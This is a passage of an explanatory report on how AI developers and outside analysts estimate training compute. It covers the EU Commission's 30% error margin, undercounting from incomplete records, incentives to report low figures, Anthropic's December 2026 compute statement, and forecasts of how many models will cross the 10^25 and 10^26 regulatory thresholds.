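Confusing number formats can cause a larger error, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer should not adjust the total for the format, but it must use the peak speed for the format it used. Using the FP8 speed for a BF16 run, with utilisation measured against the BF16 speed, would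 double the estimate. Some sources also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, though chip makers usually count them as two. Mixing the two conventions can halve or double a total.

If a developer uses several types of chip, the Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works when all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. Suppose half the chips are H100s at 35% utilisation and half are older A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, at 50%. Averaging the speeds and the utilisations separately gives a total 10% too high, because the faster chips have the lower utilisation. The developer can avoid this by calculating a total for each type and adding them up. The Commission recommends the same approach when the number of chips changes.

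Some variation remains even with careful records. Meta found that the speed of its Llama run changed by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. Guessing utilisation can cause much larger errors. A developer that assumes 40% utilisation reports a fifth too little compute if the real figure is 50%, and a third too much if it is 30%.

### What the 30% margin permits

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission explains that precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when training is not yet complete.

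For the invented developer's reported figure of 8.0 × 10^24, the margin gives these limits:

0.7 × (8.0 × 10^24) = 5.6 × 10^24

1.3 × (8.0 × 10^24) = 1.04 × 10^25

The true total may therefore already be over 10^25. This is possible for any report above about 7.7 × 10^24, which is the threshold divided by 1.3. A report as high as 1.43 × 10^25 is also compatible with a true total at or below the threshold. Between those two figures, an estimate can meet the Commission's standard without establishing whether the model is over the threshold.

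The 30% margin is a share of the reported estimate. If it were a share of the true total instead, a report of 8.0 × 10^24 could mean a true total of up to 1.14 × 10^25, and the zone of doubt would begin at 7.0 × 10^24.

The 30% margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. If the invented model's true total were 1.02 × 10^25, the developer's estimate would be acceptable, but the model would still be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission does not specify how confident the provider must be that the true total lies within the margin, or whether a total near the top of the range is as likely as one near the middle.

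A developer with good records should be able to stay within 30% for ordinary pre-training, as both Llama comparisons do. Small errors can still combine to exceed that margin. If a developer assumed a utilisation figure that was a fifth too low and also missed a tenth of its chip-hours, it would report 72% of the true total, so the true total would be 39% above the reported one. Either error alone would have stayed within the margin.

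### Estimates from outside the company

Outsiders use the same two formulas with less information. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, but a utilisation figure for only 63. So when it estimates compute from hardware, it usually has to assume utilisation based on similar models from the same period.

Epoch AI's estimate for iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, combines a disclosed figure with two assumptions. The developer had disclosed about 2,500 chip-days of use on Nvidia V100s. Because the developer was a major company, Epoch AI assumed it used a 16-bit number format, which gives each chip a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation. The result was 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

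Secondary sources can misreport even published inputs. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours, but Meta's model card gives that figure as the total for three models. Using the total for the largest model alone raises the hardware estimate by 27%. The site also reported 16.55 trillion training tokens, which Meta's researchers had calculated as the ideal number for a slightly smaller model.

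When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). It collects models whose compute and scores on many benchmarks are known, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute the undisclosed model probably needed to reach its scores. To check the method, it leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the estimates stay reasonable. It also considers what is known about the developer's computing resources.

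This approach works best when the models use compute with similar efficiency, and Epoch AI recommends comparing only such models where possible. If a developer has found a better training method, its model will score well for the compute it used, and the estimate will probably be too high. The estimate is also less precise near the top of a benchmark's curve, where a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly.

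Epoch AI grades its records by confidence and defines each grade as a 90% interval. Applied to an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24, the grades are far wider than the Commission's margin:

| Standard or grade | Margin | Range around 8.0 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's tolerance | 30% either way | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 | 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
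| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 | 8.0 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of 31 | 2.6 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^26 |

The lowest grade applies to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI based its estimate on second-hand reports from which it could roughly work out the hardware and training time. If an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 had this grade, the model's actual training compute could be far below the European threshold or above California's.

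The grades are deliberately broad and can make a compute figure look less certain than it is. A figure gets the grade "Confident" if the developer reported it directly or if Epoch AI had to assume only the utilisation, which usually introduces much less than a threefold error. Each grade also reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a doubtful dataset size can lower the grade of a model whose compute is well documented.

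Outside estimates can also differ in scope from the legal count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses "training compute" to mean a model's final training run, excluding experiments. The Commission also excludes exploratory research, but it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which may not be part of the final run. An outside figure could therefore be correct for the final run and still be lower than the total the developer has to report.

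## Why self-reported and incomplete records can undercount

Leaving work out of a training compute total can only make it too low, whereas a wrong guess about utilisation can make it too high or too low. A developer will undercount if its records are incomplete, however carefully it measures the work they include.

### A simple model of the error

A simple equation separates the two problems:

R = T × (1 − m) × e

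*R* is the reported figure and *T* is the true total, as before. The omitted share, *m*, is the fraction of the true total missing from the developer's records. It lies between 0 and 1, so the factor (1 − *m*) can lower the reported figure but never raise it. The last factor, *e*, is the random error in measuring the recorded work. It is 1.1 if the measurement is 10% too high and 0.9 if 10% too low, and it averages 1 over many reports.

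Across many reports, the random errors largely cancel out, but the omissions don't. If developers leave out 10% of their compute on average, the average of a thousand reports will be about 10% too low, just as it would be with ten. This shortfall is called reporting bias. The equation ignores errors that overstate compute, such as counting the same chip-hours twice or including evaluations that the rule exempts. Those would need a separate term, and there is no evidence on how common they are.

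How far random errors cancel within a single report depends on whether its parts share the same error. Suppose a total has five equal components and the typical error in each (its standard deviation) is 30%. Each component is a fifth of *T*, so its typical error is 0.06 × *T*. If the errors are independent, some will be high and others low, and together they come to:

√5 × 0.06 × T ≈ 0.13 × T

The typical error in the total is then about 13%. But if the developer used the same wrong utilisation figure for all five components, every error has the same direction and size, and they simply add up:

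5 × 0.06 × T = 0.30 × T

The error stays at 30%. Splitting a calculation into more parts doesn't make it more accurate if every part relies on the same assumption.

The components of training compute are rarely equal in size. If pre-training is 80% of the total and four smaller activities are 5% each, independent errors of 30% in each component still produce a typical error of about 24% in the total, because pre-training dominates the sum.

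Suppose now that the invented developer measured its recorded work perfectly, but that its records omit 20% of the true total. The reported figure is 8.0 × 10^24, so:

T = (8.0 × 10^24) / (1 − 0.2) = 1.0 × 10^25

The model's true total is 10^25 operations, exactly at the European threshold, so any further training would take it over. An easy mistake is to add 20% to the reported 8.0 × 10^24, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 and puts the model below the threshold. This is too low because the missing 2.0 × 10^24 operations are 20% of the true total but 25% of the reported one.

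That gap is smaller than the 30% margin the Commission allows. A developer could omit up to 23% of its compute and stay within that margin if it measured the rest exactly. A developer that knew about the omission could hardly call the lower figure its best judgement, but one that was unaware of it could meet the Commission's standard in good faith.

The closer a reported figure is to the threshold, the smaller the omission needed to put the true total above it. For a report of 5.0 × 10^24, the true total exceeds the threshold only if the records omit more than half of it, while for a report of 9.5 × 10^24, any omission over 5% is enough. Random error can add to an omission or offset it. If the invented developer had also measured its recorded work 10% too low, the true total would be 1.11 × 10^25; if 10% too high, the total would be 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold despite the omission.

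### How records become incomplete

A missing entry counts as zero in a sum, so an incomplete total looks the same as a complete one. To notice the gap, the developer has to know which entries should be there.

Records are often incomplete when a developer builds on weights trained elsewhere. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute that produced them, but the weights contain no log of their training. The developer can read the number of parameters from the file. The architecture formula also requires the number of training tokens, which may be known only to the original developer. If the original model was a merger of several models or a fine-tuned version of an older one, the developer has to trace the history of each of those too. An estimate with a wide range is better than a blank entry, because a blank is in effect an estimate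 of zero.

Records can also be spread over several cloud accounts, because a company may rent chips from more than one provider and its teams may have separate accounts with the same provider. Suppose the invented developer used three accounts, for 5.0 × 10^24, 3.0 × 10^24 and 2.0 × 10^24 operations. If the person compiling the total doesn't know about the third, the result is 8.0 × 10^24, even though every invoice is correct. Adding up all the company's invoices would include the missing account, but it would also include work on other models and services for customers.

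Later training is easy to miss because it may happen months after the main run, often under a different team. This mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning, which can take significant compute.

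Suppose a developer stops recording when pre-training ends, at 8.0 × 10^24 operations. If pre-training is 90–99% of the total, the true figure is between 8.1 × 10^24 and 8.9 × 10^24, and the gap doesn't change the model's legal status. If later training takes 20% of the total, the estimate Erben and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, the true figure is 10^25. Recording only pre-training, which was adequate a few years ago, would now leave out the operations that bring the model to the threshold. It is still correct to leave out exempt work, such as training a reward model.

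Some models were trained before developers had any duty to record compute. A developer that trained a model in 2023 had no reason under the AI Act to keep its logs. By now it may have deleted them and closed the cloud accounts, and the engineers who ran the training may have left. Some providers will have to reconstruct their totals before the August 2027 deadline for older models. Missing records for an old model can also affect the compute total for a new one, because a developer may start training from the old model's weights.

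An incomplete record gives a minimum for training compute, provided the recorded work is accurately measured. If the surviving entries total 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is over the European threshold regardless of what is missing. The gaps matter only when the recorded total is below the threshold.

A developer is unlikely to forget a large pre-training run, because it occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks and many people work on it. Accidental omissions are more likely to affect smaller, older or scattered work, so an omitted share of 5% or 20% is more plausible than one of 80%. The main exception is a developer that inherited its model from someone else, since the training it didn't witness may account for most of the total compute.

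### The one-third rule for modified models

Missing records also affect downstream modifiers, the Commission's term for companies that modify another developer's model. Under its one-third rule, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This is an indicative criterion, like the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

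To apply the rule, a modifier has to know the original model's compute, which the original developer may never have published. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold:

| Original model | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of its actual compute | A third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
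| Other general-purpose model | A third of its actual compute | A third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The substitutes are usually much stricter than the real figure would be. If an original model without systemic risk took 6.0 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2.0 × 10^24 before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know can use only 3.3 × 10^22, about a sixtieth as much. Missing information normally makes a company less likely to have legal duties, but here it makes a modifier more likely to have them, so the modifier has a good reason to look for the original figure.

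An error in the original developer's figure also affects the modifier. If the figure is too low, the one-third threshold based on it is also too low, and the modifier may take on duties it doesn't have. If the figure is too high, the modifier may wrongly conclude that it has no duties.

The substitutes only help decide whether the modifier is a provider, and don't fill in the missing part of the cumulative total. Suppose a company spends 4.0 × 10^24 operations modifying a general-purpose model, and knows only that the original model's compute was between 10^23 and 10^25. The company is clearly a provider under the substitute rule, so it should count the compute behind the weights it started from. That puts its total between 4.1 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, so it still can't tell whether the modified model is over the threshold for systemic risk.

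The rule can also leave no company responsible for adding up a model's total compute. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company modifies it with another 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the modification used just under a third of the original compute, so the second company would not normally be a provider, and the first developer had no part in the modification. The combined total goes unreported because of the rule's scope, even if both companies' records are complete and accurate.

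### Why incentives might push figures down

Missing accounts and lost logs can explain an undercount without any motive. But many critics of self-reporting also expect developers to lean towards low figures because low figures suit them. The argument has five premises:

1. Passing a threshold costs the developer something, such as the work of evaluating the model and reporting incidents.
2. The whole cost begins at the threshold, so a developer close to it can avoid all of it with a small change in the figure.
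3. The developer calculates the figure and has some discretion over how.
4. The penalty the developer expects for a figure that is too low is smaller than the cost it avoids.
5. The people who compile the figure respond to these incentives, whether or not they realise it.

If all five are true, reported figures for models near a threshold will tend to be lower than the true totals.

The first premise is generally true, but the cost varies a lot between companies. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models has less to save by staying below a threshold than one starting from nothing. The second premise limits the argument to models near the threshold.

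The third premise is hard to dispute, because a developer can choose between the hardware and architecture methods and, under the Commission's rule, has to judge for itself whether an unused batch of synthetic data counts.

The fifth premise can hold even if no one lies. A developer whose first calculation gives 1.02 × 10^25 will probably check it again and look for items that the rule exempts. If the first calculation gives 9.8 × 10^24, it may see no need to check. Every correction the developer makes could be valid, but it only looks for corrections when the figure is above the threshold.

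Choosing between methods has a similar effect. Suppose a developer makes two independent estimates, each right on average with a typical error of 15%, and always reports the lower one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lower of the two is too low on average by the typical error divided by √π:

15% / √π ≈ 8.5%

Either estimate would be defensible by itself. A report that gives only the lower one provides no sign that the developer made a choice.

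A developer may also misreport deliberately, by leaving out work it knows it should count or by describing that work as exempt. In the simple model, this raises the omitted share just as a forgotten account does, so the size of a gap doesn't show what caused it.

Developers can stay below a threshold without misreporting. A company that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations might shorten it to 9.5 × 10^24 to avoid the duties. This may frustrate the purpose of the law, but the reported figure would be true. If developers reported totals just under 10^25 for many models, that pattern alone would not show how many of the reports were false.

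The fourth premise is the most uncertain because it depends on how likely someone is to discover the error. There is also less evidence about compute for this premise than for the others, since independent parties have checked hardly any developers' totals.

### Evidence from taxes and methane

Spain's tax authority uses a similar threshold. Its Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. If firms ignored this threshold, the number of firms would decline fairly smoothly as revenue rises. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) instead found a cluster of firms reporting revenue just below €6 million, and concluded that firms were deliberately staying below the threshold to avoid stricter enforcement.

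This supports the second, third and fifth premises, because firms with some control over a self-reported figure responded to a threshold that brought closer scrutiny. As with compute, a firm can get below the threshold by doing less business or by reporting less of it, so the cluster does not directly measure false reporting.

The response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez took this to mean that monitoring and traceable records reinforce each other. Tax inspectors can monitor a firm more effectively when its sales also appear in other firms' books, so such a firm has more to lose by attracting their attention. If the same is true of compute, a regulator that gets better at checking models above the threshold could give developers a stronger motive to report figures below it, unless it can check those figures too.

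The comparison with Spain has limits. Firms of any size have a motive to underreport revenue because doing so lowers their tax, whereas compute isn't taxed. Spain also has enough firms to distinguish a cluster from chance. A regulator couldn't run the same test on compute, because far fewer models come close to 10^25 operations and developers below the threshold don't routinely report their totals to the Commission.

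In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) compared the official US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory with ground measurements at individual facilities, which they checked against aircraft observations in areas that account for about 30% of US gas production. They estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the inventory total. In the simple model, this is an omitted share of about 38%.

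Alvarez and colleagues say the gap probably exists because the inventory's methods miss methane that escapes under abnormal operating conditions. The EPA builds the inventory largely by multiplying amounts of equipment and activity by average emission rates, not simply by adding up companies' declarations. The gap shows that a careful calculation can leave out a large part of the total when it relies on assumptions about normal operation, and that collecting more data of the same kind need not reveal the omission. It doesn't show that companies lied. A compute total based on the planned training run could have the same weakness if the developer later added stages that weren't in the plan.

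The 38% figure is a poor guide to undercounting of compute, because methane can leak unnoticed from many thousands of sites, while somebody has to pay for every hour that a chip runs. The Spanish and American cases show that self-reported or incomplete totals can be too low, with a motive in one case and apparently without one in the other, but they can't be used to estimate how often or by how much AI developers undercount.

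### Fines, whistleblowers and reasons to overstate

The usual reply to the incentive argument is that developers risk penalties for false reporting, but the expected fine depends on the chance of discovery. Under the AI Act, a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If it thought the chance of discovery was 5%, the expected fine would be at most €15 million, which might be less than the cost of compliance. At a 50% chance, it would be up to €150 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

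Fines are less effective against honest omissions, because the Commission can impose them only when a provider acted intentionally or negligently. The threat of a fine still gives a provider a reason to search for missing records, unless the search could create more trouble than it prevents. A provider that finds an old omission has to correct its figure and may have to explain why it didn't notify the Commission earlier.

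Whistleblowers make it risky to hide a large training run. Many engineers know roughly how many chips a company used and for how long, and any of them could compare that with the company's claims. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. SB 53 protects employees who disclose violations only if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who manages a cluster.

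These protections help only if someone realises there is something to report. An engineer may know about a third cloud account without knowing that the compliance team left it out, and the compliance team may not know the account exists. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large, deliberate falsehood than a collection of small gaps.

Some developers also have reasons to overstate their compute. Investors and customers may take a large training run as a sign of a strong model. A cautious company that can't tell which side of the threshold it is on may choose to notify the Commission and accept the duties rather than risk a fine. But a low figure can be good publicity too, because it suggests that a company trains its models efficiently.

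A developer has the strongest incentive to undercount when it is close to a threshold, would find the duties expensive and doesn't expect anyone to check. When those conditions don't hold, an undercount is more likely to come from incomplete records than from this incentive.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Most of the largest developers keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed some information about the company's compute in a post on X. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He reportedly added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used much less.

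Anthropic's chief science officer repeated the figure on the same day, as IT之家 also reports. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A developer can lower it with better data or methods as well as with more operations, so it does not measure compute.

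Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have verified the figure McCandlish reported. It is also less informative than a notice to the European Commission would be, because McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of the models, without totals for each model or an account of how Anthropic counted compute.

#### What the figure includes

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that a follow-up post on X confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. If so, the figure covers the stage that has grown most in recent years. It is still unclear whether it also counts the compute used to produce synthetic data and inherited weights.

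机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two posts, describes 10^26 as a limit on a single training run. It also reports Kaplan's remark that AI research still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The European rule counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a model whose training run took fewer than 10^26 operations could exceed that number under the rule.

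Inherited weights could make a similar difference. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue pre-training existing models instead of starting each one from scratch. Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later turned it into a new one with another 5 × 10^25. Each run is below 10^26, but the second model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. McCandlish's figure may already include such earlier training, but the published statements don't make this clear.

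The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Nesov points out that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5.

#### Comparison with outside estimates

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that ten notable models across the industry would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. This doesn't conflict with McCandlish's statement, because even if the forecast was accurate, all ten could be other companies' models or exceptions that the statement's wording allows.

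Nesov's earlier estimate is a more direct comparison. Before the statement, he had guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After it, he assumed roughly a quarter as much and revised the assumptions behind his figure:

| Assumption | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
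| Compute by the architecture formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The totals in the last row are calculated as 6 · P · D. The number of tokens (D) depends here on the number of parameters (P), so a smaller model lowers the estimate through both factors. Nesov also changed his guess about the number format from FP8 to BF16 and halved his estimate of how many chips Anthropic had needed.

None of the individual changes is extreme, but together they move the model's estimated compute from three times California's threshold to below it. An outside estimate that can shift by a factor of four with a few plausible changes to its assumptions is too imprecise to show whether a developer has omitted 20% of its compute.

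The revised estimate is also no longer independent of the claim. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit what McCandlish had said, so the estimate's agreement with the claim is not evidence that McCandlish was right. If other researchers adjust their methods in the same way, any error in Anthropic's figure will spread to the estimates people might use to check it.

There is good reason to think outsiders would overestimate training compute in this case. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and such gains tend to make estimates based on benchmark scores too high. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see its competitors' data.

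#### Earlier figures and costs

Anthropic had made similar claims before. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar cost for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rejected rumours that it had cost billions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*.

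A rough calculation shows that the cost and compute claims for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip, the price DeepSeek assumed for its slightly different chips, $20–50 million buys 10–25 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions. But both figures came from Anthropic, so their agreement shows only that its claims are consistent with each other.

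A company's total spending is even less informative about a single model. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about seventy runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each. Anthropic could clearly have afforded to exceed the threshold, but the total doesn't show how it divided the money between training, research and serving customers.

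#### What the statement can settle

If McCandlish's claim is accurate, some of the most capable models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which would show that a developer can reach the frontier without crossing California's threshold. This conclusion doesn't require an exact total for every model, and a moderate undercount would matter only for models close to the threshold. A model with a reported total of 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed 10^26 only if Anthropic had omitted more than 70% of the compute used to train it.

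The statement isn't enough to determine which Claude models are frontier models under SB 53. An official would also need to know each model's total compute and whether that total includes earlier training of the same weights. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a limit of 10^26 doesn't determine a model's status there. McCandlish suggested that some Claude models lie between the two thresholds. IT之家 reports him saying that a limit of 10^25, which Anthropic has proposed for American rules, might cover more Claude models.

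That proposal also makes it harder to explain the statement as an attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic was using its low figures to argue for a rule that would apply to more of its own models, and McCandlish said that publishing them hurt the company competitively. But Anthropic had other reasons to prefer a low figure, which supported its policy argument and made its research look efficient. These motives justify asking to see the totals and the counting method, but they are not evidence that the claim is false.

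## Forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed

Gaps in past records also distort forecasts, because people usually project future compute from past figures. A developer has to predict whether one planned model will pass a threshold, which depends mostly on the company's own plans. A regulator deciding how many staff to hire needs to know how many models will pass it by a given year. That depends on how fast the whole industry is growing and how developers divide their compute between large and small models.

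### What a provider has to forecast

Under the AI Act, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training starts, so a provider needs to forecast its training compute before the main pre-training run. It can use the same hardware and architecture formulas as for a finished model, entering expected values, such as the planned number of chips and the utilisation it hopes to achieve, instead of measured ones.

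The European Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about how likely a crossing has to be before a provider must notify. They tell providers to notify if their estimate meets the threshold, but they also say a provider may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. The Commission doesn't attach a percentage to that phrase. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 is below the 10^25 threshold, but the second test might still require a notice because a small overrun would take the model past it.

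Total training compute can change a lot after the first estimate. Training may run longer than planned, or the provider may abandon it early. Updates after release also add to the total, including any that another company makes on the provider's behalf.

Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to plan for. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months, but doubts that such growth could last much more than a year. A hypothetical plan might allot 7.6 × 10^24 operations to pre-training and 0.4 × 10^24 to reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.0 × 10^24. The model would reach the European threshold of 10^25 if reinforcement learning grew sixfold, to 2.4 × 10^24. At tenfold growth every four months, normal industry practice would change that much in about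 three months, roughly the length of a large pre-training run, so a sensible plan could be out of date by the time pre-training finished.

### The probability of crossing

A single estimate doesn't show how likely a model is to cross. For that, the developer also needs to know how far the final total might differ from the estimate. Errors in training compute tend to multiply, because the total is a product of quantities such as chips, time and utilisation. It is therefore convenient to assume that the natural logarithm of the final total follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of crossing is then:

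P(crossing) = 1 − Φ((ln K − μ) / σ)

- *K* is the threshold, here 10^25 operations.
- *μ* is the natural logarithm of the median forecast, the total that the model is equally likely to end up above or below.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the final total, which measures how uncertain the forecast is.
- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean.

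Go back to a point before the invented developer began training, and treat 8.0 × 10^24 as its median forecast of the final total, not as a record of operations already used. Let *σ* be 0.30. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the final total will be within a factor of 1.35 of the median, or between 5.9 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25. The calculation is:

ln(10^25) − ln(8.0 × 10^24) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223

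P(crossing) = 1 − Φ(0.223 / 0.30) ≈ 23%

The model will probably stay below the threshold, but a chance of nearly one in four is too high to ignore.

The result depends heavily on *σ*, which is invented here. A real developer could estimate it by comparing its forecasts for earlier models with their final totals. The Commission's 30% margin isn't a standard deviation, so the developer shouldn't use it as *σ*. If a developer were 90% confident that the final total would be within 30% of its estimate, *σ* would be about 0.16, and the probability of crossing would be only 8%.

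### Why omissions matter more than noise

Now add random measurement error with a log standard deviation of 0.15, independent of the uncertainty about future training. Independent errors combine through their squares:

σ = √(0.30² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.335

P(crossing) = 1 − Φ(0.223 / 0.335) ≈ 25%

The measurement error is half as large as the original uncertainty, but it raises the probability by only about two percentage points.

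An omission has a much larger effect. Suppose the developer based its forecast on an earlier model whose records left out 20% of the true total. If the new forecast leaves out the same share, the corrected median is exactly at the threshold, so the probability of crossing is 50%.

The probabilities for other omitted shares are:

| Omitted share | Corrected median | Probability without measurement noise | Probability with measurement noise |
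|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 × 10^24 | 23% | 25% |
| 5% | 8.4 × 10^24 | 28% | 30% |
| 10% | 8.9 × 10^24 | 35% | 36% |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.14 × 10^25 | 67% | 65% |

Random error widens the range of possible totals in both directions, while an omission means the whole range should be higher. An omission of just 2.3% raises the probability of crossing the threshold as much as the measurement noise does. No amount of noise can raise that probability above 50% while the median stays below the threshold, but a large enough omission can raise it close to 100%. If the corrected median is already above the threshold, noise slightly lowers the probability because it makes the total more likely to fall short.

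A bell curve may also describe a company's plans poorly. A developer may be choosing between stopping at 7.5 × 10^24 and adding a stage that takes the model to 1.1 × 10^25. If it thinks there is a 40% chance of adding the stage, the probability of crossing is 40%, and a median with a standard deviation would obscure this. A developer can also stop just short of the threshold on purpose, which makes crossing less likely than the formula suggests. Once training starts, the operations already used set a minimum for the final total, so the developer should replace the original forecast with one for the remaining work.

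### How many models will cross

Adding the probabilities for individual models gives the expected number of crossings. If ten developers each had a model like the invented one, the expected number would be 2.3, or 5 if all ten had omitted 20% of their compute. Nobody outside the companies has such a probability for every model, so researchers forecast the number of crossings from industry trends.

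*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. It starts from Epoch AI's database of notable models and takes the largest model of 2024 to be the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then assumes a particular distribution of training compute across models of different sizes.

That assumption becomes more important as the largest models grow. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so in 2024 a model needed about a quarter of the largest model's compute to exceed 10^25. When the largest model takes 5 × 10^26 operations, a model needs only a fiftieth of that compute to exceed the same threshold. A forecaster therefore has to know how many medium-sized models there will be, as well as how fast the largest ones are growing.

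The forecasts below are running totals. Each entry gives the median, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

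At the European threshold, the median roughly doubles in 2025 but grows by only about 40% in 2028. The number of new models still rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. The range also widens, with the upper figure going from 1.5 times the lower one at the end of 2024 to about three times the lower one by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning compare their figure of 23 models at the end of 2024 with the 24 that Epoch AI had found. The close match is reassuring about the starting point, but it isn't an independent test, because their model uses Epoch AI's data. The comparison also can't test the growth they project for later years.

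#### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Its list runs to about mid-2025, and 33 is close to halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025. This rough check suggests that the forecast was on track, but it is weak evidence about the total at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out that they crossed it. Kumar and Manning expected the same number to cross in all of 2025, so the uncertainty about existing models is as large as a year's projected growth.

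Many of the 33 are also uncertain, and Epoch AI grades only nine of its estimates "high-precision". Six models have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so if every estimate were 25% too high, the correct count would be 27. Independent errors would partly cancel out in the count.

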